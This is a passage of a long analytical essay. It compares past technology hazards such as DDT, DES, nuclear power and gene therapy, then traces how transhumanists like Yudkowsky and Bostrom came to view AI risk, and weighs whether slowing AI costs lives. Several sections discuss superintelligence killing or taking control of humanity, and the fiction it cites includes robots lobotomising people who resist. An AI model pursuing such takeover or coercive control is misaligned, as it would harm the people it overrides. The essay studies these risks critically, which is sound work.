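The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects, and received a Nobel Prize for it in 1948. By then the Allies had used it against the lice that spread typhus in wartime Naples. People also hoped it would increase harvests and end malaria, and much of this hope was justified. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had nearly three million malaria cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963.

American government biologists found in the mid-1940s that heavy spraying of DDT killed fish and birds, and by the early 1950s researchers had found the chemical in human fat and breast milk. American use still grew until 1959. Rachel Carson brought the evidence to the public in *Silent Spring* (1962), and the chemical industry campaigned against her book. In 1967 Derek Ratcliffe showed that British birds of prey had been laying eggs with thinner shells since the late 1940s. The United States banned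 most uses of DDT in 1972.

Hope for health explains little of this delay, because American farmers sprayed DDT on cotton to control pests cheaply, not to fight malaria. Companies wanted to sell it to them, and the Department of Agriculture, whose job was to help farmers, also registered pesticides until 1970. Ignorance played a part too, since nobody knew for twenty years that DDT thinned birds' eggshells. DDT's wartime fame may have made people slow to suspect it was harmful, but no one measured that at the time.

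Giving up DDT could also be dangerous. Ceylon cut back its spraying once malaria had almost gone, and by 1969 it had more than half a million cases. The American ban came three years later, so it can't have caused this. The 2001 treaty that restricts DDT still allows countries to use it against malaria.

### Diethylstilbestrol

British chemists made diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, in 1938. From the 1940s, doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, although researchers had already used oestrogens to produce tumours in animals. In 1953 a trial of about 1,600 women at the University of Chicago found that DES did not prevent miscarriages, yet American doctors went on prescribing it for another 18 years.

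Doctors stopped prescribing diethylstilbestrol (DES) to pregnant women after Arthur Herbst and colleagues reported in 1971 on eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant. Later that year, the FDA advised doctors not to prescribe it during pregnancy. By then, several million American mothers and children had been exposed to it.

Ignorance largely explains why doctors missed the cancer, which appeared in the patient's daughter some twenty years after the prescription. It doesn't explain why they kept giving a drug that a large trial had found useless. Companies made money from DES, but nobody held a patent on it, so no single firm had a fortune at stake. The law was weak, since until 1962 American manufacturers had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. (Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries,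 maimed thousands of babies.)

Hope seems to have mattered more with DES than in the other cases. Doctors wanted to offer something to patients who had miscarried. Most of these women carry a later pregnancy to term without treatment, so doctors would have seen DES appear to work again and again. Hope led them to overestimate the drug's benefit, whereas the usual suspicion about AI is that hope leads people to underestimate the danger. The result was just as bad, because a drug that does nothing isn't worth any risk.

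### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In a less famous part of his forecast, recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, he also expected an end to great famines and "a lifespan far longer than ours", as people came to understand what causes ageing. Others had said similar things since the war. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) quotes a senator who hoped in the 1940s that atomic energy would bring greater freedom from toil, hunger and disease.

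The electricity companies, which would have to buy the nuclear reactors, were unimpressed. One company's president called electricity "too cheap to meter" a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill.

The government also published its first estimate of the danger in 1957, when Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident with failed safety systems could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the commission polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Congress knew of the hazard when it passed the Price–Anderson Act that year. The act capped liability for an accident at $560 million, which the anti-nuclear group WISE International points out was less than a tenth of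 the estimated damage. Legislators who had read the Brookhaven report knowingly accepted the danger and let the public bear most of the cost.

The commission began concealing the hazards later, after Congress asked for an update to WASH-740 in 1964. Reactors had grown, so the new figures were much worse, at up to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The commission did not publish them. It had hoped to put them in context by showing that such an accident was improbable, but one contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among a thousand reactors. A second estimate was so low that even its most pessimistic figure implied about one accident in a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs. The commission's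 own staff considered both estimates useless.

The companies that sold reactors were more confident. General Electric estimated that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than one in 400 trillion, while independent experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. An industry body said that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". Wishful thinking or commercial interest could equally explain these statements.

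Another problem was that the commission was supposed to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1971 a court ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards, and in 1974 Congress gave the regulation of reactors to a separate agency, which began work in 1975. A much fuller study of accident probabilities came out that same year. Critics attacked it, but it had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

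The early estimates can now be checked roughly against the operating record. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with severe accidents at three plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. A rate of one severe accident per 500 reactor-years would have produced about 40, and a rate of one per million would almost certainly have produced none. The pessimistic estimate was about ten times too high, and the optimistic one was more than a hundred times too low. The comparison is loose, since the estimates concerned American designs and the Three Mile Island reactor released little radiation.

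### Gene therapy

Gene therapy promised to treat inherited diseases by giving patients a working copy of a faulty gene. Progress was slow. In 1995, a review for the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, warned of significant problems in all basic aspects of the therapy.

Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes a trial that began two years later at the University of Pennsylvania. It concerned a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Without a transplant, about half of those born with the disorder die before they are five. The researchers put the missing gene into a disabled virus and gave increasing doses to adults with a mild form of the disorder. They were testing safety, so none of the 18 volunteers could expect to benefit. The last volunteer, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger, received one of the highest doses on 13 September 1999 and died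 four days later from a severe immune reaction to the virus.

The researchers had seen warnings. Some monkeys had died after a dose about 15 times larger for their weight, and earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions so serious that the team should have paused under the trial's rules. The team did not promptly tell the FDA about the deaths or the reactions, and the consent form did not mention the monkeys. Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly that day for him to qualify for the trial.

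James Wilson directed the institute and sponsored the trial. He and his family owned 30% of a company that gave the institute more than $4 million a year and had the rights to market his discoveries. When another firm agreed to buy the company in 2000, his share was worth about $13.5 million on paper. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision. Even if he was right, a scientist who believes he is close to a cure has a reason besides money to continue despite bad results, and there is no way to distinguish the two motives in the record.

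The family's hopes are easier to follow. Gelsinger knew he might die and said his death could help doctors save sick babies. His father defended the researchers for months because he thought the treatment had been working, but at a public meeting in December 1999 he learned that it had never worked in a human. He had overrated the benefit after talking to one of the lead researchers, so misinformation explains his mistake at least as well as hope does.

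The problem went beyond one laboratory. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH and FDA reminded researchers that they had to report serious harms in gene therapy trials, and nearly 700 reports soon arrived, some of deaths before his. Officials had not enforced the existing reporting rules. The FDA shut down the institute's trials in January 2000, and the government then increased inspections and set up a public database. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* attributes the field's later troubles to the death. Wilson told Scientific American, in *Tribulations of a Trial*, that the death had brought them on but that a difficult time was coming anyway.

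### Stopping a hazard and undoing the harm

People managed to stop or reduce all five hazards once they decided to act, but they could not always undo the harm.

| Technology | From strong grounds for doubt to a change in practice | What could recover | What could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radium water | 1925 to 1931 | People who had drunk little of it | Heavy users, whose bones kept the radium |
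| DDT | Mid-1940s to 1972 (United States) | Bird populations, over decades | Residues that lasted for many years |
| DES | 1953 to 1971 | Prescribing, almost at once | The daughters' raised risk of cancer |
| Nuclear power | 1957 to 1975 | Rules and reactor designs | Badly contaminated land, for generations |
| Gene therapy | 1995 to 2000 | The field, which later produced approved treatments | Gelsinger's life |

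The delay before a harm appears matters as much as whether the harm can be reversed. Gelsinger's doctors knew within a day that something was wrong, and they stopped the trial after one death. DES did its damage long before anyone could see it, so stopping its use in 1971 could not help the women who had already been exposed in the womb.

### Fears that came to little

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a laboratory microbe might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume under strict safeguards. The NIH issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, and no epidemic followed. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy human insulin made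 by bacteria.

Laboratories have since done vast numbers of such experiments under much lighter rules, so most of the feared dangers probably never existed, though the precautions may have prevented a disaster. The alarm did fairly little harm, since the pause lasted months and insulin arrived within a decade. Although the committee that the NIH set up in 1974 to oversee such research grew out of this excessive caution, it later approved the trial in which Gelsinger died, by 12 votes to 1 with four abstentions.

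Fear of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) did more harm than the vaccine itself. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between the vaccine and autism after studying 12 children. Large studies found no link, and most of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the suggestion in 2004. British health authorities recommended the vaccine throughout, but many parents refused it, and measles later spread among children who had not been vaccinated.

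Officials can also be so afraid of one danger that they pay too little attention to another. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* how 12 soldiers at an American base fell ill in January 1976 with a flu resembling the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." An adviser's suggestion to stockpile the vaccine until the disease spread got no proper discussion. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when doctors noticed more cases than usual of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 of the vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million of the rest. The government stopped the programme, and the expected flu epidemic did not occur.

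Fear of the flu had made a new vaccine look like the safe choice, and hope had played little part. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time, since the disease could have killed millions.

### Counting false alarms

Anyone can extend either list, so it would help to know which kind of mistake is more common. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known attempt to learn from such cases. The first volume, in 2001, described only hazards on which governments acted too late, including asbestos. The agency had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and judged none suitable. Maynard called this a very odd result in a review also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*. He pointed out that companies may abandon a promising drug after a worrying laboratory test, and nobody will ever learn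 whether it would have hurt anyone.

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap in the second volume. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and counted one as genuine only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and scientists had later become at least 67% confident that it didn't exist. Four passed. Adding up their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
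|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

The US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a fungus to ruin the crop again, but the fungus did far less damage than it had in 1970.

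Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of their count for labelling highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The Scientific Alliance, a British group hostile to the precautionary approach, complained on the Cambridge Network site that the researchers relied on their own judgement to set the confidence threshold. It wrongly said that they considered the MMR question open, but it had a reasonable objection to their definition of a false alarm. The definition excludes the MMR scare, one of the most harmful of recent decades, because parents rather than a government acted on it.

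The DDT case shows another weakness in Hansen and Tickner's definition of a mistaken precaution. Critics had complained about how restricting DDT affected malaria, and Hansen and Tickner answered that DDT posed a real risk. It did, but a precaution against a real risk can still cause more deaths than it prevents, and their definition excludes such cases.

The number of false alarms also depends on the undecided cases. If governments had regulated all 32 of those hazards and half had proved imaginary, the number would rise from four to 20. Of the 32 cases labelled either real or false, four, or one in eight, were false. Neither figure is the share of all precautions that prove needless, because the 88 cases came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, who chose what they considered good examples. The 88 do not include Asilomar, perhaps the best-known precaution in modern biology.

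### Why a list of cases cannot give a rate

Disasters make better stories than technologies that cause no serious harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 promising technologies cause serious harm, and that historians write about 80% of those 50 but only 2% of the rest. Their books would cover 40 harmful technologies and 19 others, so a reader would think that about two-thirds of promising technologies cause serious harm, when the true figure is 5%.

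Selection can also hide disasters, because people may never trace a slow harm to its cause. That nearly happened with DES, but the cancer it caused was so rare that eight cases stood out. A more common disease would have been much harder to connect with a drug that the patient's mother had taken.

The five main cases all combined great promise with a serious hazard, so they can't show that the promise led people to overlook the hazard. To show that, we would have to compare them with promising technologies that turned out well and harmful ones that inspired little hope. Insulin saved dying children in the 1920s, and doctors quickly learned to manage its main danger, low blood sugar. Lead in petrol offered motorists little more than smoother engines, yet governments took half a century to act on warnings about it. Hope is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for people to neglect a hazard.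 It may still make neglect more likely, but to measure that, researchers would have to collect all the warnings people gave about new technologies in some period, record how much the public hoped for from each technology, and only then find out which warnings were right.

A study of past technologies could not measure how often a technology wipes out humanity, because everyone who consults the historical record lives in a world where that hasn't happened. They would find no extinction in the record whether earlier generations had been safe or only lucky.

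## How did transhumanist hope turn into concern about AI, and for whom?

In the 1990s, several of the people reasoning about whether AI could cause human extinction had come to the subject hoping that AI would save them from death. They were transhumanists, who think people should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other human limits. Some became the best-known people warning about AI, while others still want it as soon as possible. They argued in public and in writing, so readers can compare what they believed then with what they said later.

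### The Extropians

Many of them met on a mailing list run by the Extropy Institute in California. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, describes the Extropians as libertarian transhumanists who hoped to eliminate disease, suffering and even death. They might do this by changing human genes, by nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) or by uploading their minds into computers. They wanted superintelligence to help achieve these goals.

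The Extropians had heard warnings about AI, despite their hopes for it. Muehlhauser (2012) traces worries about machines' goals back to a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, in which robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere with everything people do and lobotomise anyone who resists. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In the opening lines of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that popularised the word "singularity", Vernor Vinge asked whether people can guide events "so that we may survive".

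### Yudkowsky's case for hurrying

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he joined the transhumanists. In *Sites*, a message announcing two new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He assumed that a superintelligence would be good, since it would understand morality better than people do.

By 1997 he had an argument that building one was right even if one doubted this. He reconstructed it eleven years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, and it went roughly as follows:

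1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, all outcomes are worth the same, so building a superintelligence can't make anything worse.
3. If it has one, people have failed for 2,500 years to work out what it is, and need a superintelligence to find it.
4. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is.

Suppose m is the probability that life has a meaning, and G is what the world would gain from a superintelligence in that case. The expected gain from building one is then

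m × G + (1 − m) × 0 = m × G,

which is positive however small m is, as long as G is positive. No evidence of danger could count against the plan. If someone objected that a superintelligence would kill everybody, Yudkowsky could answer that either killing everybody was right, or nothing was right and the objection had no force.

Yudkowsky's argument took "right" to mean whatever would compel any mind that understood it. But there may be nothing like that, and people may still care very much whether they live. An AI could then have no interest in keeping them alive, however intelligent it was.

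Bostrom told Yudkowsky something close to this on the Extropians' list in December 1998, and Yudkowsky (1998) quotes him in reply. Bostrom observed that some very intelligent people are wicked, and argued that a superintelligence might recognise what is good and not be moved to do it. He thought its designers should therefore build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and take as many precautions as they had time for.

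Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He said people would get the rules wrong and a powerful AI would then enforce their mistakes. An AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He gave a 1% chance that such constraints would bring paradise when humanity would otherwise have been exterminated. He thought it better to let the AI look for the correct values by itself, and to do so soon, because delay would only make things worse. Alignment researchers still worry about badly specified values, but Yudkowsky's conclusion then was the opposite of theirs.

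Bostrom also argued for precautions because people would want a superintelligence to be kind to them and let them upload their minds. Here the wish for a longer life supports caution, since people would have to survive until they could upload. Yudkowsky replied that it would be immoral to ensure such kindness.

By September 1998, Yudkowsky had stopped counting on his own rescue. In a message that month, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he admitted that his earlier faith in ethical superintelligences, which would upgrade him rather than kill him, had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires" (Yudkowsky, 1998). He now accepted that they might take everyone apart for spare atoms, but he wrote that his dedication to the singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0% and 90%.

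This is an extraordinarily high risk tolerance, but at least by his own account that autumn, neither it nor his haste came from a fear of death or a hope of living longer. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

His reasons soon changed again. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity and a superintelligence could prevent that. He expected public opposition and said supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and evade any rules that passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. In July 2000 he and his backers set up the Singularity Institute to carry out the work.

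### How he changed his mind

*That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of Yudkowsky's later essays, dates the change to that year, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, probably would, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to regret his generosity. The 1997 argument had left out this possibility, but Yudkowsky at first saw it as a small flaw to fix. He began designing a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI in case it found no values by itself. Working on the details taught him how little he understood the problem.

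Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated whether a superhuman mind would be benevolent as an open question, and described how one might design it to be. He still meant to build one. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he stopped only in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw that a working version would have killed him and everyone else.

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky describes his own wishful thinking. He recalls noticing in 1997 or 1998 that nanotechnology might end humanity, and wondering how he could have missed something so obvious. He concluded that he must have been "too emotionally attached to the benefits I expected from the technology". Even so, he kept his existing plan and found a new reason for it, which was to beat nanotechnology.

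He describes the years after that differently. He had written at length about why it made sense to tolerate the risk of a fatal mistake, but the possibility "had never been really real to me". He compares himself to a teenager who knows that cars crash and doesn't wear a seat belt. So his fault by then was failing to act on his estimate of the risk, rather than estimating it too low.

His account may not be fully reliable. He wrote it as a convert, in a series of essays meant to teach readers to reason better, and a foolish younger self served that purpose. He also admits that he doesn't trust his memory and finds his old writings too painful to reread. But the messages from the 1990s survive, and they confirm what he says he argued, though not what he says he felt. His plan outlasted at least three justifications for it: that superintelligence would be good, that it might be worth dying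 for, and that it would arrive in time to stop something worse. Motivated reasoning often looks like that, but so does having several honest reasons for the same plan, and the documents can't entirely rule that out.

Yudkowsky denies that his love of technology was the ultimate flaw and blames a double standard instead. He asked whether he was allowed to believe views he liked, but whether he was forced to believe views he disliked. The two explanations are compatible, because a double standard depends on preferring some views to others, and his love of technology could have supplied that preference.

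Yudkowsky kept the wish, and went on to defend transhumanism as a simplified form of humanism, on the ground that if death is bad for a child it is bad at any age. But he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, gives the Singularity Institute's aim as lowering the risk of a catastrophe. He also challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of his premises about dangerous AI Caplan denied. The first premise, which Caplan (2016) accepted, included the claim that AIs are "not automatically nice", which is almost word for word what Yudkowsky had earlier refused to accept from Bostrom.

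Yudkowsky's politics changed more slowly. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he still doubted that any law could delay AI for long. By 2023 he wanted governments to be ready to bomb a data centre that broke an international agreement on AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, president of the same institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. The ban has to be worldwide because a project banned in one country can move to another, as Yudkowsky knew when he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*.

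A reader of the 2008 essays asked him how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current views. The question was fair, because someone who has been certain and badly wrong about superintelligence may have learned from the mistake or may have overcorrected. His change of mind is not in itself evidence that his new view is correct.

### Bostrom's path

Bostrom's writings express both hope and fear from the beginning, so they don't really support the idea that he moved from hope to fear and back again.

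Bostrom found the Extropians in 1996, as a graduate student in London, and soon co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and less libertarian. A friend from those years told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of an "understandable desire to live forever". Bostrom wears an ankle band with the details of Alcor, the cryonics company he has joined. But in his first paper on superintelligence, in the 1990s, he already warned that people would probably create it even if no one could guarantee it was harmless. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, and a year later he argued in "Astronomical Waste" that, if future lives count, safety matters far more than speed.

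In Bostrom's most hopeful work, "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon has eaten thousands of people every day for so long that wise men explain why this is natural and even good. Engineers finally build a missile that kills it, and the king grieves that his people could have done so years earlier and saved millions. The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom is criticising the habit of accepting a horror because it has always been there. The story does not mention AI. Its missile cannot destroy the kingdom, so the king has no good reason to wait. Anyone who takes the fable as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence has to assume that superintelligence cannot destroy the society that builds it.

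*Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about a dangerous helper. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl to protect them, and put off learning how to tame owls until they have found an egg. The book made Bostrom famous as a pessimist. Its closing sentence calls reducing existential risk humanity's main moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". On the impersonal view, possible future people count as well as those alive now. Bostrom also wrote that anyone who takes the person-affecting view, which leaves out those possible people, has more reason to hurry, because nearly everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century.

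In 2015, Nick Bostrom told the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian why his book *Superintelligence* was so gloomy. He thought there was more to say about the risks of AI than the benefits, and that discussing the risks was more useful because people who know about the pitfalls can avoid them. Earlier that day, he had told an audience of AI researchers at the Royal Society that it would be tragic if they never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity.

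Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for if AI went well and machines did everything better than they could, a question he had earlier left aside. His 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition. It considers the choice from the standpoint of people alive today and favours fairly short delays.

Readers disagree about Bostrom's paper. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls it "a striking evolution in his thinking". It also reports that Beff Jezos, the best-known promoter of effective accelerationism, welcomed Bostrom as an ally, and that the philosopher Émile Torres thought the paper showed much of what is abhorrent about Bostrom's ethics and character. Others wondered why he now stressed the interests of existing people after so long stressing those of future people.

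Bostrom's values may have changed. He may also have felt his age, since he was 42 when Khatchadourian noticed his annoyance at the first signs of decline, and he is now in his fifties. Or he may have returned to a question he raised in 2014 but did not pursue. His texts favour this last explanation, because the premise was already in the earlier book and the new paper explicitly leaves out the impersonal view, but they can't rule out the others. A philosopher's wishes may influence what he chooses to write about, even if each step of his argument is sound.

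Bostrom's main claim in the paper is about how much risk is worth taking, and he means it to hold even for readers who think the danger is very great. So even if a growing wish to survive led him to write the paper, that wouldn't be a case of hope making AI look safer.

### Others with the same wish

Kurzweil never went through a conversion like Yudkowsky's. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that people would merge with their machines, and someone who expects that has less reason to see AI as a rival species. Aaronson, the computer scientist whose Bay Area friends asked why he wasn't terrified, shares Kurzweil's hopes but thinks the singularity is far off. In *The Singularity Is Far* he agrees that suffering has no redeeming value, and says he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to rid the world of loneliness, disease and death.

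It is harder to tell whether the hope of longer life motivates the newer accelerationists. Effective accelerationism grew up on social media from 2022, and its founders wrote more about the growth of intelligence and civilisation than about staying alive. Giulio Prisco, the transhumanist who wrote the Mindplex article, nevertheless thinks that fear of death drives many accelerationists. He blames their atheism, and argues that they push forward recklessly because they "feel doomed to the irreversible non-existence of certain death" unless superintelligence arrives in their lifetimes.

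Prisco offers no evidence for this beyond his acquaintance with such people, and he is a counterexample. He considers life after death possible, so he doesn't need AI to save him, yet he wants to accelerate with "only a very tiny bit of caution" because he thinks that creating superior minds is humanity's cosmic duty. In this he resembles Yudkowsky at 18 more than Kurzweil. Others have humbler motives. At the Royal Society meeting, Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, why he continued his research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

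### Is it a religion?

To some outsiders, the transhumanists' quarrel about AI looks like one between religious believers. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies. In both he found people who feel trapped in a bad world and a failing body, expect a new world soon, and look forward to living in it in a purified form. He thought such promises also helped robotics win prestige and money. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that people think the argument about AI is about technology, "but it is really about religion".

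Yudkowsky's message of September 1998 is a clear example of Geraci's point. In it, he looks forward to the day when humanity "awakens from its dream" and to a "Final Dawn", and he promises that the singularity will give meaning to the dead. This helps explain why the idea attracted people who had left religion, and why they were ready to devote their lives to it.

One Extropian replied that immortality is "mathematical, not mystical". People have to take a prophecy of resurrection on faith, whereas they will be able to see whether a mind upload works. Nobody can run that test yet, so it doesn't help much in judging the forecast that uploading will work. The religious pattern includes a hell as well as a heaven, so if it makes people too ready to believe that AI will rescue them, it may also make them too ready to believe that AI will destroy them. Geraci's comparison gives no way of telling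 which effect is larger.

### Is it an ideology?

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres make a broader charge, tracing seven movements to twentieth-century eugenics and its goal of a superior humanity. They call the movements TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which seeks to spread intelligence through the universe), rationalism (here, the community around Yudkowsky's writings), effective altruism (which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time) and longtermism (which gives great weight to people who may live far in the future).

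Gebru and Torres argue that people who promise paradise from AGI and people who warn that it will kill everyone belong to the same camp. Both groups treat AGI as enormously important, which draws money and talent towards it. Meanwhile, they say, AI companies exploit workers, reproduce discrimination and gather power. They would rather have engineers build systems for specific tasks, which can be tested for safety in ways that a machine meant to do everything can't.

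The two groups did grow up together. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came from the same mailing list, as did Anders Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. When Yudkowsky blogged about his own folly in 2008, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented on the post. Legg objected that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race.

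It is harder to show that the fear depends on the ideology. Alan Turing said in 1951, decades before the Extropians, that people should expect machines to take control at some point. Someone who has no interest in cosmic destiny and would be content to die at 80 can still object to dying at 40 because a company lost control of its AI.

James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of the charge in 2023. They complained that it treats constantly quarrelling groups as a single conspiracy and ignores a long left-wing tradition of hoping that machines would free people from toil. Prisco answers Torres more angrily, saying he detects hatred of anyone who dares to imagine avoiding death. Torres had remarked that the idea of avoiding death appeals to far-right Americans. Neither comment helps establish whether AI can end ageing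 or how likely it is to kill people before it could do so.

### One wish and several conclusions

Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both want to defeat death, but Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built by anything like present methods will kill everyone, while Kurzweil thinks that people can control it. So wanting to defeat death doesn't by itself determine how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Yudkowsky's own history is better evidence of this than the comparison, because he and Kurzweil differ in many other ways. Yudkowsky wanted to end death both when he favored building superintelligence quickly and when he later favored a ban. In between, he stopped believing that intelligence brings goodness with it.

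This doesn't show that the wish had no influence. If Yudkowsky remembers correctly, it seems to have delayed his change of mind by several years. It may also be lowering the estimates of people who are already afraid. For example, a transhumanist who puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% might have said 40% if he had wanted less from AI. Nobody would notice a difference of that size among people whose estimates range from very low to near certainty, and a handful of famous writers is too small a sample to reveal it.

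## Does slowing AI cost lives?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, anyone who delays it lets people die who would have been saved. Accelerationists, who think delay does more harm than it prevents, can therefore argue for speed even if they have no wish to live longer themselves.

### The argument for speed

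In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argued that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because AI is a "universal problem solver" that could find new cures and prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He called deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been suppressed "a form of murder".

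Andreessen did not weigh these deaths against any that AI might cause. A Fortune columnist (2023) asked about deaths from AI, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine.

Writers on online forums about AI risk have made a more careful case for speed. One accelerationist argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of people now alive, including readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. Opponents often reply that extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. The accelerationist rejects this reply because counting every possible future person would make everyone now alive count for almost nothing. But the writer admits that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

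A critic objected to calling a pause in AI development a "harm". If a scientist retires a year before she would have discovered a cure, the critic argued, the disease kills the people she would have saved, and nobody blames her. The accelerationist answered that a pause is different because a government would be forcing scientists to stop, like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating. That distinction seems right, but the comparison leaves out the reason for stopping. We would judge the gunman differently if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital.

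The word "murder" is harder to defend. A legislator who delays AI to prevent a catastrophe doesn't intend anyone's death. If a sincere mistake about AI could make someone a murderer, the charge would apply equally to a person who rushed AI and caused everyone's death. But the deaths would be a real harm of delay whatever we call them, and we can estimate how large that harm is.

### Counting the deaths

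At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die in a year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive. A year's delay then costs 62 million lives, and it saves more than that if it lowers the catastrophe probability by more than

62 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from 10% to 9%, but not if it reduced it only to 9.5%. On the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, a far smaller reduction would justify the delay.

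It may be more reasonable to assume that AI would prevent half of all deaths rather than all of them. Some people die in accidents that no medicine could help, and many die today of diseases that doctors already know how to cure. On this assumption, a year's delay would result in 31 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and a reduction in risk of 0.37 percentage points would offset them.

If the cures arrive ten years after AI, a year's delay leads to as many deaths as it would if they arrived immediately, but different people die. Suppose AI comes in 2030 and its cures in 2040. A year's delay moves the cures to 2041, and about 62 million people die during that extra year. Someone who is going to die in 2032 gains nothing from speed. That includes the sick man in the earlier example, who had two years left and hoped for ten extra months, so for his own sake he should accept no risk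 at all.

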